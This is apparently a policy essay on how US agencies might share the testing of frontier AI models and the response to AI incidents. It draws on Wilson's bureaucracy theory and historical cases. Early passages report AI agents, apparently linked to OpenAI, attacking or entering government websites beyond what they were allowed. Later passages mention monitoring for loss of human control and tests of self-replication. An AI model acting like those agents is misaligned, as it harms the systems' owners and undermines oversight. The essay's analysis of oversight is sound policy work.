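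The Insider's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI атаковали сайт Минобразования США*, a Russian summary of Associated Press reporting, describes findings by Transluce, a laboratory that evaluates AI models. Transluce found that agents probably linked to OpenAI had attempted a crude attack on the website of the Education Department's civil rights office. The attack failed. Transluce also found uncontrolled activity involving the Justice and Commerce departments and five state governments, but it couldn't trace all of this to OpenAI.

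It isn't publicly clear whether any federal agency led the response. OpenAI and Transluce found the activity, OpenAI notified the organisations it thought its agents had affected, and the Education Department checked its own website and reported no damage. Relying on a company to report its own agents can be slow. Australia's prime minister said an OpenAI agent had entered a government health statistics portal in June, and that the company didn't tell his government until 10 September.

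This is roughly what we would expect if several agencies could respond and none was eager to take charge. The evidence is weak, though, because the FBI doesn't normally announce its investigations, so one agency could have taken the lead without outsiders knowing. Lack of legal authority and lack of staff are also simpler explanations for the apparently limited response, and they explain it at least as well as a wish to avoid the task. The AI agents that reached the SEC's sites had taken only public information, federal hacking law fits unintended break-ins poorly, and CISA was short of staff.

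### The Super Intelligence Force and the Justice Department

On 4 October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of the Super Intelligence Force. Its other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. Bessent and Vice President JD Vance will also take part, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). Trump did not mention a budget or staff for the Force in his announcement.

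Clayton said, in remarks quoted by Townhall, that the president asked for the group, so presidential orders explain its creation better than any agency's wish for jurisdiction. Clayton became intelligence chief only in August, so he wasn't in the job when Commerce was resisting an evaluation centre in the intelligence chief's office. But that office, which didn't get the centre in the June order, now has a leading role in coordinating AI policy across the government, including Commerce.

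The Force doesn't take testing away from any agency. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, the Force's suggestions for responding to incidents will rely on existing legal authority. Wilson would still expect agencies to be wary of it, because a coordinator can ask them to share information and then recommend changes to their work. An agency could protect itself by quickly claiming part of the subject as its own.

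The Justice Department may have done this. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that on 5 November the department announced a task force of that name under two officials who report to the attorney general. It will protect American AI technology from foreign states, international criminal organisations, and people or companies engaged in fraud. Prosecutors have always pursued such opponents. The list does not include developers that accidentally lose control of their own agents, even though such accidents had been in the news for months and had apparently involved the Justice Department itself.

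An agency's choice of AI work fits Wilson's rules best in this episode. The department claimed responsibility for the familiar part of a new problem and left out the part that would have required it to judge whether a company's research was under control. Someone who thinks agencies mainly seek to grow would have expected a broader claim, and no new funding was reported that could explain the narrower one.

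Legal authority is again a strong rival explanation, because the Justice Department prosecutes crimes and accidents often aren't crimes. The department already had orders to prioritise AI-assisted hacking, so it wasn't choosing freely. A task force under two existing officials is also a small commitment. Attorney General Todd Blanche promised that the task force would work in partnership with Clayton, which could mean that they regularly share evidence or could mean very little.

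The Force's report is due around the start of February 2027, if its 120 days run from Trump's announcement. If it proposed that one agency receive every report of an AI system entering someone else's computers, and that Congress pay for the staff, the FBI, CISA and the NSA would have to say whether they wanted the job. Their answers would be better evidence about Wilson's claim than anything they did in 2025 or 2026.

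## How should a shared risk be assigned if agencies guard their autonomy?

If Wilson is right, a president or Congress should decide who will do a new task before deciding how much to spend on it. An agency whose staff regard the task as a distraction may take the money and assign its weakest people. A direct order may not help much either. President Obama usually favoured releasing prisoners from Guantánamo Bay when the State Department had found a country to take them, but Congress required the secretary of defense to certify that each release was safe. *Agencies as Adversaries* (Farber and O'Connell, 2016) describes meetings at which Pentagon officials did not argue against a release, after which nothing happened. A former State Department official compared the experience to "punching a pillow". The Pentagon may have sincerely feared that the prisoners would fight again, but it could still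 frustrate a president for years without openly refusing.

If Wilson is only partly right, Congress has more options. On the modest reading, a large enough budget will win over a reluctant agency, so Congress can compare that expense with the cost of building a new agency. If agency heads mostly want credit, Congress can promise full credit to everyone who contributes. If they fear blame, it can promise not to punish honest failures, but an agency with nothing to gain or lose from the result has no reason to try. Ting also finds that a legislature that can't offer bonuses never gains by giving one agency two tasks.

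Congress's own committees limit its choice, however. Farber and O'Connell point out that committees guard their jurisdiction and often settle disputes by giving each committee's favoured agency part of the same subject. Much of the jurisdiction that agencies share probably began as such a bargain.

| Arrangement | If agency heads put autonomy first | If enough money can win them over |
|---|---|---|
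| Add the task to the agency with the closest core mission | the agency does the familiar parts and neglects the rest | it does the whole task if Congress pays generously for the unfamiliar parts |
| Create a new agency | the new agency wants the task, but older agencies treat it as a rival | older agencies help if Congress pays them for it |
| Divide the task at clear boundaries | each agency looks after its own part, and problems that cross the boundaries go unattended | Congress can pay one agency to handle those problems |
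| Put a coordinator above the existing agencies | agencies share only what costs them little | agencies cooperate if the coordinator controls part of their budgets |

### The agency with the closest mission

An existing agency can usually start soonest because it already has staff, legal powers and supporters. But it is hard to judge which agency's mission is closest to the new task. In 1956 the Social Security Administration must have seemed the obvious choice to run disability insurance, because it kept records of workers' earnings and knew how to send out cheques. Giving it the job led to the missed deadlines and poor morale that Wilson described.

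Sometimes no existing agency is a good fit for a task. Congress might have done better to consider the clerks' daily work, which was closer to that of the Veterans Administration, since it already judged how disabled people were. But veterans' groups would hardly have welcomed millions of other claimants, and Wilson's rule about hostile constituencies suggests that the Veterans Administration would have resisted too.

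Congress can put the task in a separate unit of an existing agency, with its own budget and promotions. That protects the staff from colleagues who dislike their work, but it comes close to creating a new agency.

### A new agency that wants the job

davekasten used to think that a new threat called for speed, and therefore for agencies that already existed. Reading Wilson made him doubt this, since those agencies may fight the task even if they are offered an unlimited budget. He suggests that the government should perhaps first try to set up new agencies that want such jobs, and his examples of new jobs include preparing for possible threats from superintelligent computer programs. His models are the SOE and the OSS, the British and American secret services of the Second World War, which he admits made plenty of mistakes.

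He also doubts that Congress would cooperate. He thinks it probably wants to fight the creation of a new agency even more than existing agencies want to fight new tasks, and he says he has no theory of how to change that.

Even a new agency that wants the work may not survive opposition from older agencies with more allies. William Donovan, who ran the OSS, wanted the work, but Hoover and the armed services resented him, and President Truman abolished the OSS within weeks of Japan's surrender. A new agency that does survive will develop its own core mission, and in 20 years it may be just as reluctant as the older agencies to take on the next unfamiliar threat.

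The UK AI Security Institute is the most relevant test of davekasten's idea. The British government started it as a taskforce in 2023 with £100 million and made it a permanent part of the science department later that year. The institute hired researchers from AI companies and universities to test models, so its staff had no older mission that the work could disrupt. It also took up the part of the subject that fits the four American departments worst. In 2025 it published tests of whether AI agents could copy themselves onto other computers and began funding outside research on keeping AI systems under human control.

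This gives davekasten's view some support, but the institute also had a prime minister's backing and far more money than its American counterpart. With the same advantages, an existing agency might have done well too. The institute also depends on companies to give it their models voluntarily, so its results don't show how a new agency would fare if it had to order a company to stop.

The British government also avoided davekasten's problem with legislatures, because a minister can create a unit inside a department without a new law. The Biden administration did the same when it set up the AI Safety Institute inside Commerce. But no law protected the American centre when the White House silenced it. The British institute survived a change of government in 2024, though the new ministers happened to want it.

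### Merging old agencies into a new one

Congress formed the Department of Homeland Security almost entirely from existing agencies, combining 22 of them and about 180,000 employees. The department had 60 days to open from the signing of the law in November 2002. Its first secretary, Tom Ridge, started work in a double cubicle, and the Coast Guard had to give him a travel card.

The Partnership for Public Service's *Securing the Future* (2011) describes turf wars, low morale, resistance from the merged agencies, and poor control of money and contractors. Many of these problems persisted eight years later. Most of the people interviewed still thought the merger was right, but many of them had helped build or run the department.

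Outside scholars were harsher. Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast argue in *Crisis Bureaucracy* (2006) that President Bush supported such a large department partly to advance domestic aims unrelated to security, and that this came at the expense of homeland security. By giving the agencies new security duties without new budgets, they say, he forced them to take resources from their older work. The Coast Guard, for example, also enforces environmental and safety rules, and Cuéllar reports in *Hidden Environmental and Regulatory Implications of Homeland Security* that its move into the department constrained this work, as a bipartisan group of legislators had feared. Perrow, in *The Disaster after 9/11*, calls the department dysfunctional and argues that the most effective counterterrorism measures were taken outside it.

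Wilson's theory helps explain these results. A merger changes who an agency's head reports to, but customs officers and disaster planners still do different work and have different ideas of success. Congress also did not reorganize its own committees, so 88 committees and subcommittees had some authority over the department. Still, an underfunded merger would probably have gone badly even if nobody had cared about autonomy, and nobody knows how the 22 agencies would have performed separately.

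The merger may have had the unexpected benefit of reducing congressional influence over disaster money. *The Political Economy of FEMA* finds that states with members of Congress on the committees overseeing FEMA, the federal disaster agency, received more disaster money before the merger but not after it. It also finds that states that mattered politically to the president still got more disaster declarations.

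### Clear boundaries

Congress tried dividing a task in 2010, when it decided to regulate swaps, contracts in which two parties exchange payments that depend on something like an interest rate or a share price. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) had argued over similar contracts for decades. Farber and O'Connell recount that early drafts of the law would have made the two agencies regulate swaps together, but the final version gave most tasks to one agency or the other. Broadly, the SEC got swaps based on a single company or a small group of companies, and the CFTC got the rest. If either agency thinks the other has regulated swaps outside its share, it can sue in a federal appeals court, which must not defer to either agency's reading of the law.

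Swap dealers were registering with the CFTC by the end of 2012, but those under the SEC didn't have to register until late 2021. The boundary between the agencies' jurisdictions let the CFTC go ahead without the SEC, but it gave the SEC no reason to hurry. The SEC's share of the market was small and it had many other rules to write, so its delay doesn't prove it disliked the task. Still, Congress should expect a busy agency to put off its part of a divided task if that part is small.

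Joint work can also be slow. In another case that Farber and O'Connell describe, three banking regulators took more than a year to agree on what counted as a "small" bank.

Congress can also divide work by function, so that one agency gathers information, another sets standards and a third enforces them. Camacho and Glicksman (2014), in *Functional Government in 3-D*, argue that reformers often confuse three separate choices: whether to centralise authority, whether to let it overlap and whether to make agencies coordinate. In 2012, for instance, President Obama proposed merging six business and trade agencies to end duplication, but the new department's four divisions would still have overlapped. Dividing work by function may suit agencies as Wilson describes them particularly well, because their critical task is usually a function, such as inspecting or paying claims, and their staff may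 accept a new subject if they can handle it the way they already know.

### A coordinator

In 2004 Congress created a director of national intelligence to coordinate 16 agencies, but let them keep much of their control over budgets and staff. The office took almost two years to become fully operational and had four directors in its first six years. The Partnership for Public Service found that the director's influence depended largely on personal relationships, especially with the president. It also reported some progress in sharing information.

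Zegart was less generous in her 2006 Los Angeles Times piece *Not so smart intelligence*, which described an office that had spent its time fighting over who would brief the president while the Pentagon quietly expanded its own intelligence work. She was judging the office very early, but her complaint shows that a coordinator may seek its own jurisdiction and become another rival.

Kaiser (2011), in *Interagency Collaborative Arrangements and Activities*, distinguishes coordination, in which a lead official can give orders, from collaboration, in which the members are roughly equal. He warns that some members of a collaboration may participate little or not at all. A coordinator who can't move money or people is in practice running a collaboration. Agencies that guard their autonomy will lend such a coordinator experts when they can easily spare them, but will ignore requests that would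 change their main work.

### When overlap works as insurance

All four arrangements could still leave more than one agency doing the same work, which may be good. In a 1969 article, the political scientist Martin Landau described a flight with a rudder problem that the pilot landed safely by using other features of the aircraft. Landau thought that government could be reliable in the same way, and that reformers who removed every duplicate were removing its protection against failure.

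Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022) explains that Landau relied on mathematician John von Neumann's result that a system can be far more reliable than any of its parts. If an agency testing an AI model misses a serious danger one time in five, two such agencies testing it independently will both miss the danger one time in 25, and three will all miss it one time in 125. Overlap also reveals mistakes. Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) quotes Landau's argument that an organisation with the minimum number of parts couldn't detect its own errors.

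The arithmetic assumes that both agencies try. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, objects that earlier work treated agencies' actions as given, though each agency may respond to what it expects the others to do. In his model, overlap can help a political leader whose agencies have different goals from hers, but it helps less if even one agency largely shares her goals. Several agencies can also do worse than one, because each leaves the work to the others.

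An invented example shows how this happens. Two agencies each value finding the danger at 1, whoever finds it, and running a test takes effort that the agency values at 0.5. A test finds the danger 80% of the time, so an agency acting alone will test, because it gains 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. But if it expects the other agency to test, its own test helps only in the 20% of cases where the other one fails. The test is then worth 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, less than the effort it takes, so the agency would rather wait.

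If neither agency knows what the other will do, the only stable pattern in which both behave alike is for each to test about 47% of the time. Together they miss the danger 39% of the time, almost twice as often as a single agency would. If a test cost only 0.1, both would always run it and they would miss the danger 4% of the time. Both would also always test at a cost of 0.5 if Congress rewarded each agency for its own findings, regardless of what the other found.

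Overlap therefore provides a backup when each agency wants the work or must answer separately for its own results. When a task is expensive and unwelcome, and the agencies share the blame, each has a reason to wait for another to act. Wilson's theory suggests that agencies will compete for tasks that suit their core missions and leave other tasks to each other. Competition also has a drawback, because agencies that want credit may hide what they know.

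The agencies' mistakes also have to be reasonably independent. If two testers use the same method, or a company hides the same information from both, a second test adds very little.

The political scientist Scott Sagan similarly argued that adding guards at a nuclear plant could make it less secure, partly because each guard might rely on the others. In *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn finds some evidence that tighter security after 2001 had harmful side effects on guards at some American plants. But he notes that this shows only that the number of guards needs careful thought, and he says adding more could still bring a substantial benefit.

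Farber and O'Connell extend the case for overlap to open conflict between agencies. Agencies that disagree may work harder, correct each other's mistakes and bring out information that a single agency would have missed. An industry will also find it harder to capture two agencies than one. The drawbacks they list are duplicated effort, missed chances to cooperate and companies that play one agency off against another. They don't claim to know whether the benefits usually outweigh the drawbacks, and they think much depends on how a dispute is settled.

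Business of Government (2018) gives an example from the early 1980s. The workplace safety agency wanted chocolate makers to install material that would muffle their machines, while the Food and Drug Administration wanted stainless steel machinery to keep the chocolate clean. Both agencies had good reasons, but the manufacturers couldn't satisfy both, so a White House office had to settle the conflict.

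### What this means for testing frontier models

If the NSA did all frontier model testing, it would be well suited to the cyber tests, but biological tests would be unfamiliar to most of its staff. CAISI is a better fit for the whole job because of the work it does every day, though it is small and the White House has repeatedly overruled it. A new agency could hire people for every part of the work, including watching for loss of human control. However, Congress might take years to create it, while developers release new models every few months.

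Dividing the tests by subject would give cyber to the NSA, nuclear weapons to Energy and biology to CAISSI. Each agency would get work its staff recognise, but a company might have to deal with three testers in the 30 days the current framework allows. Some dangers would also cross the boundaries, such as an AI agent that breaks into a laboratory's computers and orders material for a virus. Dividing the work by function instead could help. CAISSI could deal with the companies and run the standard tests, the NSA and Energy could judge the classified results, and somebody else could decide how to respond. A coordinator such as Clayton could settle disputes, but only if agencies had to follow his decisions.

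Overlap looks most promising for cyber testing, because the NSA and CAISI both want to do it and have different expertise, so they would probably make different mistakes. The main danger is that a company could take its model to whichever agency was easier to please, since testing is voluntary. Requiring both agencies to test the model would prevent this, but it would also delay companies more.

Two reluctant agencies could easily do worse than one at watching for loss of control. If Congress wants this risk monitored, making one agency accountable for the result may matter more than choosing the ideal agency. This changes if a new agency wants the work, because an older agency could then check its findings without having to lead.

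Disagreements between testers would also need a rule. Under guidance on drone strikes that the Obama administration released in 2016, the Pentagon or the CIA could go ahead if the leading security agencies agreed that a strike was lawful and appropriate. If they disagreed, the president decided. A similar rule for AI models would let a release proceed if both testers were satisfied and otherwise leave the decision to the president. Agencies that value their autonomy would then have a reason to settle their differences to keep the White House out. But the weaker agency might give in too easily, and then the president would never hear about the danger it had found.
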